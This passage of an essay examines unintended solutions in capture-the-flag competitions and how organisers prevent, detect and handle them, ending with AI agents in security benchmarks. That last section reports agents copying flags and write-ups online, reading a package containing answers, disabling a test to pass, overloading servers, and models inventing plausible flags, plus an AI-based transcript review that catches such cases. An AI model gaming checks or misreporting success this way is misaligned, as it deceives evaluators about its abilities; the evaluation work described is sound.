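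Faults in these systems can also deprive teams of points they have earned. At one DEF CON final, a team attacked a service successfully for about 45 minutes but received only flags full of zeroes, according to Order of the Overflow. In the same year, a scoring error gave teams the wrong number of defence points for two days.

**Challenges exposed before release.** Organisers often release challenges in batches so that small teams and those in inconvenient time zones aren't at a disadvantage. According to Coldwind, some organisers hid the later batches only by not linking to them. The addresses were numbered, so a player could find the next challenge by changing a digit. Readers told him that public records of security certificates had also revealed the addresses of unreleased challenges. A team could solve these early and submit the flags after the release, with a short delay to avoid suspicion.

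At amateursCTF 2023, the organisers published challenges early because they were using rCTF, whose public version displayed every uploaded challenge immediately and could not hide one. At least twice, they had to scrap a challenge because they had released it too soon or left in files they should have removed.

### How competitors search

Players don't know which route the author intended, and the scoring server treats all routes alike. It makes sense for them to try the easiest ideas first and stop when one produces the flag.

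hxp's log of wrong submissions shows how cheap some of these ideas are. In a challenge about an online shop, one team submitted "shoes" and another the price of an item in Philippine pesos. On a warm-up challenge, a team sent seven variations of the same phrase in under two and a half minutes before getting it right. Somebody pasted an entire word list into the submission box. hxp chose these entries because they were funny, so they aren't typical, but a wrong answer evidently cost very little.

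Players also try standard tricks in quick succession. One of strlc's challenges blocked any web request that contained the word "flag", but players had to request a file with that word in its name. They tried capital letters, alternative encodings, unusual Unicode characters and other techniques, but none worked. Some were sure they had succeeded because capital letters worked on their own Windows computers, where file names are not case-sensitive. The intended solution was much more elaborate and depended on how the server software recognised a web address.

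Competitors examine anything that looks odd, whether or not the author meant it to attract attention. According to rCTF, solvers can spend hours on an unusual number in the source code because they suspect it is part of the trick. This wastes their time if the number is arbitrary, but the same habit leads them to flaws the author never noticed.

GitHub ran a contest, scheduled for 17 to 21 March 2021, in which each player received a private repository with the same planted flaw and had to turn read-only access into write access. GitHub (2021) reported that nearly 350 people took part and 54 succeeded, the first in an hour and 40 minutes. That player used the simplest method, which was to change a file directly. GitHub saw "many very creative approaches" from the others, and its favourite came from a player who used the flaw to formally propose a change and then approve it. GitHub doesn't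 call any of these solutions unintended, and they may all have used the planted flaw, but the contest shows that players can find many different solutions even when they all start from the same weakness.

Two write-ups show how players come to solve a challenge differently from how its author intended. In *GPN CTF 2025*, lunbun (2025) describes a reverse engineering challenge that only two teams solved. The program came in several variants for different kinds of machine, each containing part of the rules of a Sudoku-like puzzle. Players were supposed to collect the variants, reconstruct the rules and solve the puzzle.

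lunbun opened one variant and found the flag stored inside it. Half of its eight-character pieces were readable and the other half encrypted. The program appeared to use a separate key for each character in a piece, but because of the way the processor handles certain operations, the keys repeated after four characters. Guessing one letter therefore revealed another. The readable pieces looked like English written with digits and random capitals, and lunbun guessed the rest until only eight candidates remained, which differed only in their capital letters. Eight was few enough to submit them all. lunbun never touched the puzzle.

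sylvie's route through the hardest cryptography challenge at UMass CTF 2025 was anything but lazy. The player had to beat the server at poker, using a protocol that shuffles encrypted cards without a trusted dealer, and get a royal flush against four aces. sylvie considered two approaches. One required solving a discrete logarithm, so sylvie dropped it. The other was to recognise particular cards after the server had encrypted and shuffled them.

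The encryption preserved ratios, so if each number in a list was a fixed multiple of the one before, the encrypted numbers also had a fixed ratio, which a player could use to put them back in order. sylvie first thought of doubling each number, but the server altered small values in a way that broke the pattern. sylvie later realised that the ratio didn't have to be a whole number and chose 1.02. The longest list that worked had 23 numbers and the deck had 52 cards, so sylvie used three lists, of 23, 22 and 7.

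The finished program couldn't determine which end of a list came first and succeeded only about half the time, so sylvie ran it again when it failed. That was enough because a player needs only one route that works once, although the author would want to know about all of them. Later reading suggested that a ratio of about 36/35 would have been better, but by then it made no difference.

### Three testers and five hundred teams

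Competitors find unintended routes that testers miss because many more people are looking. If *n* testers or teams each have an independent chance *p* of noticing a given route, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, three testers would find the route about 3% of the time, and 500 teams about 99% of the time.

| Chance per tester or team | 3 testers | 20 teams | 500 teams |
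|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 39% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a challenge has 20 separate unintended solutions, and each person has a 1% chance of finding any given one. Three testers would have a 55% chance of finding none of them, while 500 teams would find nearly all 20. Under these assumptions, testers finding no unintended solutions is only weak evidence that none exist.

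Stronger solvers are more likely to find an unintended route on each attempt. If each solver's chance rises from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of three testers finds the route rises from 3% to 14%. At least one of the 500 teams would almost certainly have found that route anyway, so for them the improvement matters more with obscure routes. If each team's chance rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, the chance that at least one of the 500 finds the route rises from 5% to 22%.

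Second, stronger solvers can find routes that weaker ones cannot. When *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of people, so even 500 people who don't know how processors handle those operations can't find lunbun's route. But if a single team in the field has the knowledge and a 50% chance of applying it, the chance for the whole field rises from zero to 50%. One tester with unusual expertise may therefore be more useful than several who know the same things as the author.

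Attempts are not independent, because teams read the same write-ups and use the same tools. They tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things. At Ekoparty in 2020, for example, many teams tried to take control of the server with a familiar technique that could not work there because the server's default command interpreter lacked a feature the technique needed.

Suppose a route has a 10% chance of being a kind that CTF players know about. If it is, each team or tester has a 10% chance of finding it, and if it isn't, nobody will. The average chance for each is still 1%, and the chance that at least one of three testers finds the route is 2.7%, almost the same as before. But the chance that at least one of the 500 teams finds it falls from 99% to 10%. The advantage of a large field therefore depends heavily on how differently its members think. Copies of one AI model share all their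 training, so they may think more alike than rival teams do.

Testers can also be too similar to the author. Friends from the same team, who learned from the same challenges and perhaps already heard the idea, may be less likely than an outsider to notice an unintended route. Copying between competitors can make a route that one team found look as if dozens had found it independently, but it doesn't make the first discovery more likely.

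### Why authors overlook routes

Authors first choose a flaw or an idea, then build the challenge around it and test only the solution they already know.

One of sheeptester's challenges was a web page that told players whether a flag they had typed was correct. The author disguised the start of the flag, "sdctf", in the code to hide it from a simple text search, and added a decoy version of the source code. To test the page, sheeptester pasted in the correct flag and saw the confirmation message. The author never tried to recover the flag from the page, assuming it must be possible because the page had to compute the flag to check it.

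The challenge was solvable, and easier than planned, because sheeptester had forgotten to disguise the word "flag" in the page's messages. Searching for it led players straight to the code that assembled the answer, and 106 teams solved the challenge. sheeptester went through the solution as a player would only when preparing a write-up, and then discovered that the decoy interfered with the browser's debugging tools.

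Knowing about one flaw can make it harder to look for others. In the quantum game, flocto had found a bug that allowed an 87.5% win rate and treated that as the best possible result. A player later submitted a strategy that won every round. flocto was impressed but regretted not knowing earlier, because a higher pass mark could then have ruled out lucky retries.

A later change can also break a service that has passed a test. During the 2020 DEF CON final, the organisers, Order of the Overflow, merged a newer template into one service and accidentally changed a setting, so the system put new flags in the wrong place. They did not check the service again because it had received its flags correctly in the previous session. Teams then attacked it successfully but got out-of-date flags. The organisers had an automatic check for out-of-date flags, but they wrongly believed it was running for every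 service.

Lack of time makes all this worse. rCTF's *Common mistakes* mentions challenges that arrive the night before an event and solution scripts that are still unfinished when it starts. hxp planned to finish two weeks early but had completed nothing by then, and it learned to use its container software the night before the event. flocto wrote 13 challenges for amateursCTF and had no time to arrange a test run of each, so for many of them the only evidence that they worked was flocto's own script. flocto thinks testers could have caught the duplicate answer and the lucky retries.

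Challenge authors who look for unintended solutions may still be unable to rule them out. GitHub's staff found one before Ekoparty 2022 and redesigned the whole challenge, but players found more. In *2025 idekctf CTFinder Writeup*, jun0911 describes fixing the unintended solutions to a challenge at idekCTF 2025, rereading the code and still seeing places that somebody might be able to bypass. jun0911 didn't have time to test them all, and was away for about 20 hours of the competition because of a flight from Korea to Los Angeles.

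## What organisers do before, during and after an event

A few testers cannot find every route that hundreds of teams will find. Organisers therefore try to remove common causes of unintended solutions before an event, look for signs of trouble while it runs, and decide what to do about the routes that players find anyway. The published advice comes mostly from organisers recalling what went wrong at their own competitions. Nobody appears to have compared the number of unintended solutions before and after organisers adopted a particular precaution, so the size of its effect is unknown even though the reason it should help is usually clear.

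### Before release

Much of the practical advice is in two guides, the rCTF documentation and *Suggestions for running a CTF* by Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a leading CTF team that has also run its own competition.

PPP advises organisers to keep a reference solution that they can run whenever a player asks whether a challenge works. They should run it on the real competition server and check that it retrieves the flag. This catches challenges that worked on the author's computer but not on the server. Keeping a solution takes little extra work, since the author has to solve the challenge anyway, but somebody must rerun it after every change.

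A reference solution can work even if the server is configured incorrectly. At PPP's first competition, the server for one group of challenges lacked NX, a protection that stops a program from running data as code. The organisers noticed only after the event. The reference solutions would probably not have exposed this, because an attack that gets past a protection usually works without it too. PPP's checklist therefore has a separate item for confirming that the server supports the intended protections.

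PPP also wants somebody other than the author to write a solution, to make sure that players don't have to guess what the author was thinking. picoCTF recommends choosing experienced CTF players as testers. Playtesting can reveal the author's unstated assumptions, as well as easier routes the author missed. However, PPP's stated aim is to confirm that the challenge is solvable, and a tester with that aim can stop at the first flag. The organisers will learn about a shortcut only if they ask how the tester got the flag.

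The main drawback of testing is the time it takes. An event with 36 challenges would need 216 hours of testing if each challenge had the two testers that rCTF recommends and each attempt took three hours. PPP suggests that organisers who can't test everything start with the challenges that give players the least information. Players sometimes complain that challenges weren't tested enough. On CTFtime (2026), one player complained that two of the four web challenges at a March 2026 event had an unintended solution, and that some challenges seemed to lack testing. Another wanted more testing of the cryptography challenges because brute force had worked. Neither player could know how much testing the organisers had done.

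A challenge can also change after its author has tested it, because the software it runs on changes. rCTF advises authors to identify a container's base software by a fingerprint of its exact contents, because a label such as "Ubuntu 22.04" can point to a newer build a month later, with a different version of a library that the solution depends on. However, a challenge with a fixed version receives no security updates, so a flaw published after the author's last test may become an unintended solution. PPP tells organisers to keep shared machines fully patched. Organisers can follow both recommendations by freezing the challenge's own software and continuing to update the computer that hosts it.

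rCTF recommends giving every connection its own sandbox, with read-only files, no network access, and limits on memory and processor time, so that players can't alter a challenge or find each other's exploits. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, is also concerned about the organisers' own systems. Its typical example of an attack is a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. It suggests that organisers run one on their test machines before contestants try the same attack.

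rCTF says that adding a ready-made sandbox usually takes a couple of lines of configuration. Challenges that attack the operating system itself are more expensive, because a failed attempt typically crashes the machine and each team needs its own. PPP thinks they may suit finals better, where there are fewer teams. Isolation also adds another system that can fail. At the 2026 RITSEC CTF, an annual university competition, the organisers wrote the software that started separate copies of challenges only a week before the event, and it was buggy.

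**Limits on guessing.** If players could guess a secret by connecting repeatedly, rCTF suggests limiting connections from each internet address, requiring a small computation before each connection, or making the secret larger. At one attempt a second, a player could try about 1% of the values of a 24-bit secret in 48 hours, although somebody with a hundred addresses could try them all. rCTF points out that limiting connections can also affect honest players, because everyone at a venue may share one address. The required computation slows everybody down a little. A larger secret avoids both problems, but it isn't an option if the intended solution needs a small one.

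rCTF's *Things we will not implement* rejects limits on the number of flags a team may submit. A limit would punish teams for mistyping a flag or pasting the wrong text, and would do little to stop brute force. PPP prefers to avoid guessable flags, such as the name of a city, and finds it extremely annoying when organisers make players prove they are human before every submission.

Cryptography challenge writers can prevent many shortcuts by choosing numbers too large for standard tools. But PPP also wants the intended computation to take under an hour on ordinary modern hardware, so the numbers must make the shortcut slow while keeping the intended solution fast. If a challenge needs small numbers for teaching, rCTF recommends making the flag depend on understanding the problem's structure, not only on recovering the secret.

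PPP's main advice for reverse engineering challenges is to make sure that the program accepts exactly one input. It calls the failure to do so "by far the most common problem-breaking mistake" in that category. If several inputs must work, the organisers can provide a form that accepts any of them and returns the flag. This would have solved flocto's problem with the duplicate answer in the emoji puzzle, but it would have required running a server.

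### The scoring of the Cyber Grand Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, systems submitted attacks on programs and repaired versions of them. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a score based only on security would have rewarded systems for breaking the programs they were supposed to repair. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe how they and the other organisers tried to prevent this and other ways of gaming the score.

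They multiplied three numbers:

Score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the repaired program stopped working properly, slowed down or used much more memory. The security score measured how well the program resisted attacks. The evaluation score was higher for a system that had attacked successfully. The organisers multiplied the three scores, so a program with an availability score of 0 scored zero overall, however secure it was.

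To find weaknesses in the formula, the organisers imagined teams that would only attack, only defend or do nothing, and worked out what each would score. They also considered cheating between teams. The qualifying event was online and open to many participants, so one team could have registered many fake rivals and had them submit attacks it already knew how to block, which would raise its security score. The organisers therefore gave no credit for security unless a repaired program stopped at least one of the organisers' own attacks.

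The organisers changed the scoring formula for the final. The table gives the scores Price and colleagues calculate for one program, assuming that everything the system attempts works perfectly. The scores for the final cover one round against a single rival that does nothing.

| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Defend and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
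| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, doing nothing earned as much as defending, as long as nobody attacked successfully. Repairing a program also lost points, because its availability was zero for the round in which the system replaced it. Suppose a program stayed in play for 15 rounds and the system launched no attacks. If no rival could break the program, leaving it alone earned 30 points and repairing it earned 28. If a rival broke the original in every round, leaving it alone earned 15 points, while repairing it after the first attack earned 27.

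The best strategy was therefore to wait for an attack and then repair the program. The systems broke only 20 of the 82 programs, so several teams lost points by making unnecessary repairs. The organisers had introduced the penalty for replacing a program to discourage constant replacement, but it also discouraged the automatic repair that the competition was meant to promote. Price and colleagues think teams might have had more reason to defend if the organisers had kept using their own attacks in the final.

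Teams also got round the limits on memory and processor time. The organisers had set these partly to encourage teams to repair the specific flaw rather than add general protections that merely hide it. But many of the programs were so small that using slightly more memory could reduce availability to zero. To give teams some room, the organisers padded each program with an unneeded PDF file and an unneeded calculation on its contents. Teams could delete both and use the freed memory and processor time for general protections.

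The organisers limited the number of attacks per round so that nobody could flood a rival's server. One team made its attacks enter an endless loop after scoring, which used up the rival's processor time and could slow its other services. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this affected the scores. Unsuccessful attacks carried no penalty, so another team filled gaps by guessing at a secret value, and once guessed correctly.

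The organisers withheld some details of the measurements from the teams, partly to prevent gaming, and let them experiment with a test system instead. Some teams misunderstood what the organisers were measuring. Price and colleagues now recommend making the measurements clear, even though this also helps anyone who wants to game them.

### Rehearsals for the AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge used the semifinal to find faults in the competition's design. In that round, a system got credit for repairing a flaw only if it had also demonstrated the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. For the final, according to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers dropped this condition and tested each repair against every team's attacks and their own.

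The AIxCC organisers also tested their infrastructure internally, then held three rehearsals with the finalists to check the connections between DARPA's systems and the teams' and to give the teams feedback. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) made the rehearsals mandatory but unscored. The rehearsals began on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and the scored round opened on 26 June.

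The rehearsals became more realistic over time. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its winning system, lists two challenges in the first rehearsal, 15 in the second and 30 in the third. Each team's budget for computing and language models rose from $30,000 to $80,000, compared with $135,000 in the final. The time limit fell from 48 hours in the first rehearsal to six or twelve hours in the third, depending on the type of challenge, and the final kept those limits. The organisers kept the final's challenges out of the rehearsals, so teams could practise without seeing them.

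Zhang and colleagues describe several problems that affected systems in the final despite the rehearsals. Some challenges departed from the usual setup, and systems failed to start properly on them. Wireshark's 47 test programs took up 455 megabytes each, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory. The rehearsals must have exposed other faults before the final, but their overall effect is unknown because there was no comparable final without rehearsals.

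The scoring rules also left room for experiments but discouraged submitting guesses in bulk, which had carried no penalty in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers multiplied a system's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A system that was right nine times out of ten lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right one time in ten lost 66%.

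DARPA settled the list of vulnerabilities after the round so that competitors could get credit for flaws the organisers hadn't planted. The list drew on the competitors' results and the organisers' own attacks and repairs. Any flaw counted if a system could use it to crash the program through one of the approved entry points. The rules banned attacking the infrastructure and gaming the scoring algorithm, and DARPA planned audits after each round.

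Even thorough automatic tests let some bad repairs through. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler repair agents on the vulnerabilities from the final. The agents produced 53 and 57 repairs that passed all the automatic tests, but a manual review found that 20 and 26 of them, respectively, were wrong. Some of these repairs suppressed the crash without fixing its cause.

### Noticing a problem during an event

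A challenge with far more solves than its author expected may have an unintended solution. sibouzitoun discovered the problem with the scrambled alphabet this way. Organisers can also look at who solved a challenge and when. According to rCTF's *Submissions*, the platform records the time of each solve and the flags that teams tried. PPP recommends reading the wrong submissions, since they can show where players are stuck. It advises against flags that players must convert into a meaningless string of characters before submitting them, partly because organisers would learn nothing from the wrong ones.

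Players' reports are useful mainly for faults that stop a team from scoring. rCTF suggests collecting the reports in a single ticket channel so that all the organisers can see them. When a player reports a fault, the organisers should check the service and rerun the reference solution, without revealing anything about the intended route.

In a comment on Coldwind's blog post, a reader called StalkR suggested including a challenge that nobody can solve. If a team submitted the flag for it, the organisers would know that team had broken into their systems. StalkR suggested this after describing the team that took over a whole machine and collected every flag on it.

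This would be easy to set up and should produce few false alarms if the flag is impossible to guess. But it would not reveal a shortcut in an ordinary challenge, and a careful intruder could avoid detection by not submitting the flag. Honest teams might also waste hours on it, and both rCTF guides to challenge writing advise against deliberate dead ends. StalkR made the suggestion with a smiley and did not mention any event that had tried it.

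Asking teams to explain their solutions gives organisers much more information. The organisers of the 2026 RITSEC CTF did this to enforce a ban on solving challenges autonomously with AI. Players could ask a chatbot to explain a type of attack but could not give it the challenge files. An AI model may follow the intended route, but a team that leaves the work to the model has not used the skill the challenge was meant to test.

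sylvie (2026), who led the work on challenges and wrote 12 of the 36, designed several to take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI model almost no time. The organisers compared the time at which a team submitted the event's welcome flag with the time at which it solved these challenges. They also required teams to submit flags immediately, so that nobody could explain a burst of fast solves by saying that they had saved them up. Speed alone was not enough for disqualification, but it could lead to a request for an explanation.

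Players who had done the work were happy to explain it and often had opinions about the challenge. Most of the other suspected teams sent polished, impersonal documents and scripts with obvious signs of AI authorship. The organisers did not disqualify a team for a suspicious explanation alone unless it was blatantly AI-written. The log of wrong flags was their most useful evidence. AI models that failed to solve a challenge often made up a plausible flag, and some teams submitted it without checking. The organisers disqualified those teams first and heard their side on appeal.

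The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's ranking took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. These figures don't show how many teams used AI, because the organisers concentrated their search on the top of the scoreboard. sylvie is confident that a wider search would have caught many more.

About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, so the organisers made at least one mistake. They may have made more, since they judged the appeals themselves and some innocent teams may not have appealed. sylvie doubts that the methods will keep working as AI models improve. Requiring players to explain how they got the flag could also help organisers discover ordinary unintended solutions, but somebody who knows the challenge has to read each explanation.

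### After players find an unintended solution

Organisers can leave the challenge as it is, repair it, void it or release a revenge challenge alongside it.

| Response | Teams that have solved it | Teams still trying |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Keep their points | Can use the same route |
| Repair it | Keep their points | Face a harder challenge for the same points |
| Void it | Lose their points | Lose the time they have spent |
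| Add a revenge challenge | Keep their points and can earn more | Can attempt both versions |

rCTF's *During the CTF* describes unintended solutions as "common" and says that organisers usually accept them, because it would be unfair to penalise players for being creative. The author of the LINE CTF challenge with two timestamps did the same. Accepting the solution is fair to the teams that found it, but the challenge may no longer measure the skill it was supposed to.

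Repairing the original challenge can undo teams' progress, so rCTF advises against changing a challenge that any team has solved, unless it is fundamentally broken. PPP leaves the decision to organisers, case by case. If they do change a challenge, PPP tells them to announce the change somewhere permanent, rename the altered files and keep the original running where possible. Keeping the original running makes sense when the new version is easier, but it would leave a shortcut open if the repair was meant to close one.

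Voiding a challenge treats every team alike, but it takes points from those that solved it properly. Coldwind considers voiding the only practical response if somebody publicly posts a working exploit during an event, though he doesn't think he has ever seen this happen. If only the flag leaks, the organisers can replace it. rCTF also lets them remove individual solves, which is fairer when they know which teams cheated.

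A revenge challenge gives players a reason to find the intended solution without taking points from anyone. rCTF recommends considering one when the unintended route makes the challenge trivial, for example because a configuration error exposes the flag. But a revenge challenge also makes one idea worth more than others. If the original and the revenge are each worth 300 points, a team that found the intended solution at the start can use it twice and collect 600, while a team that solved a different challenge of equal difficulty gets 300.

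When organisers release a revenge challenge, players learn that the original has an easier solution. They may be able to find it by comparing the two versions with standard software that lists every line that differs. In the recipe challenge from the first section, suppose the organisers remove the forgotten flag from the settings file and publish the new archive. A player who compares the archives will see that only this file has changed, open the old copy and find the original flag, which is still worth points. An earlier version of rCTF's *During the CTF* warned organisers about this.

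rCTF's remedy is to encrypt the source code of the revenge challenge and use the original flag as the password. Only teams that have solved the original can then compare the two. The organisers need modern encryption for this, because anyone can break the old method that many ZIP programs offer. They also have to accept that a team that has not solved the original can't read the code of the new version.

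CTFinder, a challenge at idekCTF 2025, was a chat website connected to a server that looked up information about CTFs. Its author suspected before the event that some parts allowed unintended solutions. Closing every route would have made the challenge messy, and the author expected that any unintended solution would at least be difficult.

More teams solved CTFinder than the author had expected. The author checked most of them, and none of those had used the intended solution. Players had got in through the parts the author had suspected. A few teams that the author did not check, or that solved it later, may have found the intended route.

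When only two or three teams had solved the challenge, its author considered releasing a revenge version but had too little time to test the repaired code. If the new version also had an unintended solution, teams that had solved the original could have collected twice the points without finding the intended route. The author therefore decided against it and published a detailed explanation of the intended solution afterwards.

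This was a sensible decision given how little time was left. The suspicions would have been more useful before the event, when a tester could have checked them and the author could have blocked an unintended solution without affecting anyone's score.

### Safeguards that failed at DEF CON 2020

Order of the Overflow's account of the 2020 DEF CON final is mostly about operational faults, which deprived teams of points they had earned, rather than unintended solutions. It is still one of the most detailed descriptions of how experienced organisers' precautions can fail.

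The worst problems were in a service called bdooos. The organisers had designed it for special hardware that each team would have on hand. When the pandemic moved the event online, they planned to host the hardware in an office, but they lost access to the office two days before the start. They hurriedly converted the service to run on an emulator, and they think they should have dropped the service instead.

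The conversion accidentally disabled some of the ways to attack the service. The service's author was looking into whether to restore one when the merge misplaced the flags. The organisers normally encouraged using the latest template. rCTF's advice to stop making substantial changes before an event is meant to prevent such accidents, though the organisers would have found it hard to follow after losing the office.

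Players reported the fault, but the organisers misunderstood them. In the previous session, teams had complained about out-of-date flags, and the organisers had found a harmless explanation. The service published a team's flag whenever it failed a test of normal operation, and old flags sometimes stayed visible. When PPP reported out-of-date flags in the last session, the organisers assumed the same cause. About an hour later, a team called A\*0\*E also asked about the flags, and the organisers posted a clarification. They realised that something was wrong only when A\*0\*E wrote again, eleven minutes later, to say that its attacks were working but producing no valid flags.

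The organisers' policy on hints made such misunderstandings more likely. Some teams question organisers hoping the answers will give something away, a practice known as "fuzzing the organizers". To avoid helping them, Order of the Overflow kept its replies short and usually said that the service was running as intended. Afterwards, it considered making all questions public by default so that no team could gain a private advantage.

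In another incident, the organisers disconnected a team for about six minutes because they believed it had disguised the code of its repair, which the rules did not allow. The team had only compressed the program with a common tool. The organisers later apologised for not asking the team first.

Teams received useless flags at the 2018 final, so the organisers added the automatic check for out-of-date flags for 2019 and don't recall any that year. The problem came back in 2020, when they wrongly believed that the check covered every service. Of everything in these accounts, this comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It suggests that the check helped, although it covers only three events with different services and relies partly on memory. Order of the Overflow concluded that it needed a separate, repeatedly tested component that only looks for out-of-date flags.

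## What AI agents do in security evaluations

Evaluators reuse old CTF challenges partly because each comes with an automatic check. A correct flag doesn't show how an agent got it, so several groups have examined transcripts to find out. The rates of unintended or unproven success they published range from 0.3% to more than a third, largely because the groups counted different things.

### From competition to benchmark

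InterCode-CTF, an early benchmark of this kind, has 100 picoCTF challenges. They are easy, and the benchmark's developers took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each one, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *NYU CTF Bench* from CSAW, a yearly competition run from New York University. They started with 568 challenges and kept 200 after checking by hand that each still worked. Cybench has 40 harder challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In those competitions, the fastest human team's time on each challenge ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

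By the time a competition challenge becomes part of a benchmark, players or organisers have often published solutions that were not available during the competition. Zhang, Perry and colleagues thank the organisers of the four competitions they drew on for releasing detailed write-ups along with the challenges. An agent with internet access can find published solutions, and a model may have learned from them in training.

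Benchmark builders have to rebuild the machines that host the challenges, usually without help from the original authors. Many old challenges no longer run, so every Cybench task includes a solution script that automatic tests run to confirm that the task is solvable. Agents get a copy of the server's files with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which stays on a separate server. NYU CTF Bench keeps the real flag in the same file as the challenge's description and relies on its software to hide it from the model.

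Rebuilding a challenge can go wrong. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) identified 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench as possibly faulty. Nine lacked files needed to build their containers, seven relied on network addresses that no longer worked, and five had lost essential files. The other five only looked faulty because their authors had apparently included things like fake flags and hidden files on purpose. It can be hard to tell such deliberate oddities from real faults without the author's help.

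A benchmark also has no organiser watching the scoreboard and no players complaining that a challenge is broken, so a suspicious success just raises the score. But evaluators can keep full transcripts and give every attempt a fresh machine. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) reset both the agent's machine and the target between runs, so no agent can find what another left behind. They also filter flags and known write-ups out of the agent's search results.

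### CAISI's review of old transcripts

In 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, using a tool in which three AI models review each transcript. CAISI gave the reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewers also received the original score and the intended solution, such as a write-up or a working exploit. Each reviewer rated its confidence in a suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

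CTF authors hide flags in so many ways that reviewers sometimes mistook a legitimate route for a shortcut when they didn't have the intended solution, according to CAISI.

On Cybench's 40 tasks, the review found three successes by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on online answers. It found none among the other nine models. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the number of attempts varied between models. CAISI's instructions at the time didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs, so these four unintended solutions broke no stated rule. The configuration file that contained a Cybench flag was a separate problem, which agents could exploit without going online.

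Models also tried to guess Cybench flags by combining words from the challenge's description. All 14 models in that part of the review did this at least once, and some did it in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. Human players made similar guesses, which appear in hxp's log of wrong submissions. Some models edited their own copy of a target's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real server.

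Hamin and Edelman report that successful cheating occurred in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. If each of the four cases was one log, CAISI searched between 1,100 and 1,600 logs. The logs include failed attempts, so the share of *successful* attempts that relied on online answers must be higher. If a third of the attempts succeeded, for example, that share would be about 1%.

A later audit of Cybench considered only successful runs and found that 16 of 464 (3.4%) relied on public write-ups.

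On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of the logs, the same rate as on Cybench. Across the 498 tasks, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, for instance by disabling the check that had exposed it.

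### Loose checks in CVE-Bench

The rate was much higher on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a specified flaw. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by other means, usually by overloading the server. At least five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, passed some of the 15 tasks without using the specified flaw. Often, several models did so on the same task, which suggests that CAISI could remove much of the problem by repairing a few checks.

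ddkang describes other loopholes that CVE-Bench's developers found in the public version. In one type of task, an agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The check recorded only whether something had contacted that server, so agents could contact it themselves and pass. The developers noticed this in a pilot test when an agent based on GPT-4o, which they considered a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complicated task.

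In another type of task, an agent had to extract information from a database by making it pause. The check looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command appeared there even if the database never ran it.

The developers fixed both checks. The first fix affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, while the second affected nine tasks and lowered them by up to 32.5%. Some of the second drop may have had causes other than cheating. An honest but failed attack could also leave the command in the log, and the new check is harder to pass because agents must extract a particular piece of data.

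The developers also corrected two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and one that let anybody open the administrator's page. Several other tasks used the same version of a program with multiple flaws, and the developers changed these tasks so that an agent could not solve them all at once.

### Reused challenges, live challenges and web search

Lee and colleagues compared agents' results on NYU CTF Bench with their results in five live competitions in 2025. They tested three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each with two programs for running a model as a CTF agent. Each combination had up to three attempts at a challenge, at about $3 per attempt. All the agents shared one team account in each competition. To avoid disturbing the ranking, a program forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge and checked later ones itself.

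The agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. This may be because the models had seen solutions to the reused challenges in training, but those challenges may also have been easier. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. The live competitions had a somewhat higher average weight on CTFtime (39.6 against 31.6), but this rating, which is based on participation, results and players' votes, applies to whole events and is only a rough guide to the difficulty of their challenges.

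They also told agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Solves by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute the drop largely to contamination, meaning that the models had been recalling known solutions. But the instruction could also have discouraged agents from using ordinary security knowledge. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

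The evidence from web search is more direct, because the transcripts show the copying. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their two agent programs a search tool, its success rate on the reused challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They counted 71 cheating attempts, 63 in which an agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it used a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it. Players in the original competition could not have done this, because the package did not yet exist.

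The success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves across the three models, an increase of 62. The 63 copied flags could account for almost all of this increase, although some may have come from repeated attempts at the same challenge. The experiment also made copying more likely than usual by instructing the agent to begin every challenge with a web search. Lee and colleagues justify this instruction by pointing out that human players also start by looking up techniques. However, these agents found solutions as well as the general advice that players would find during a live event.

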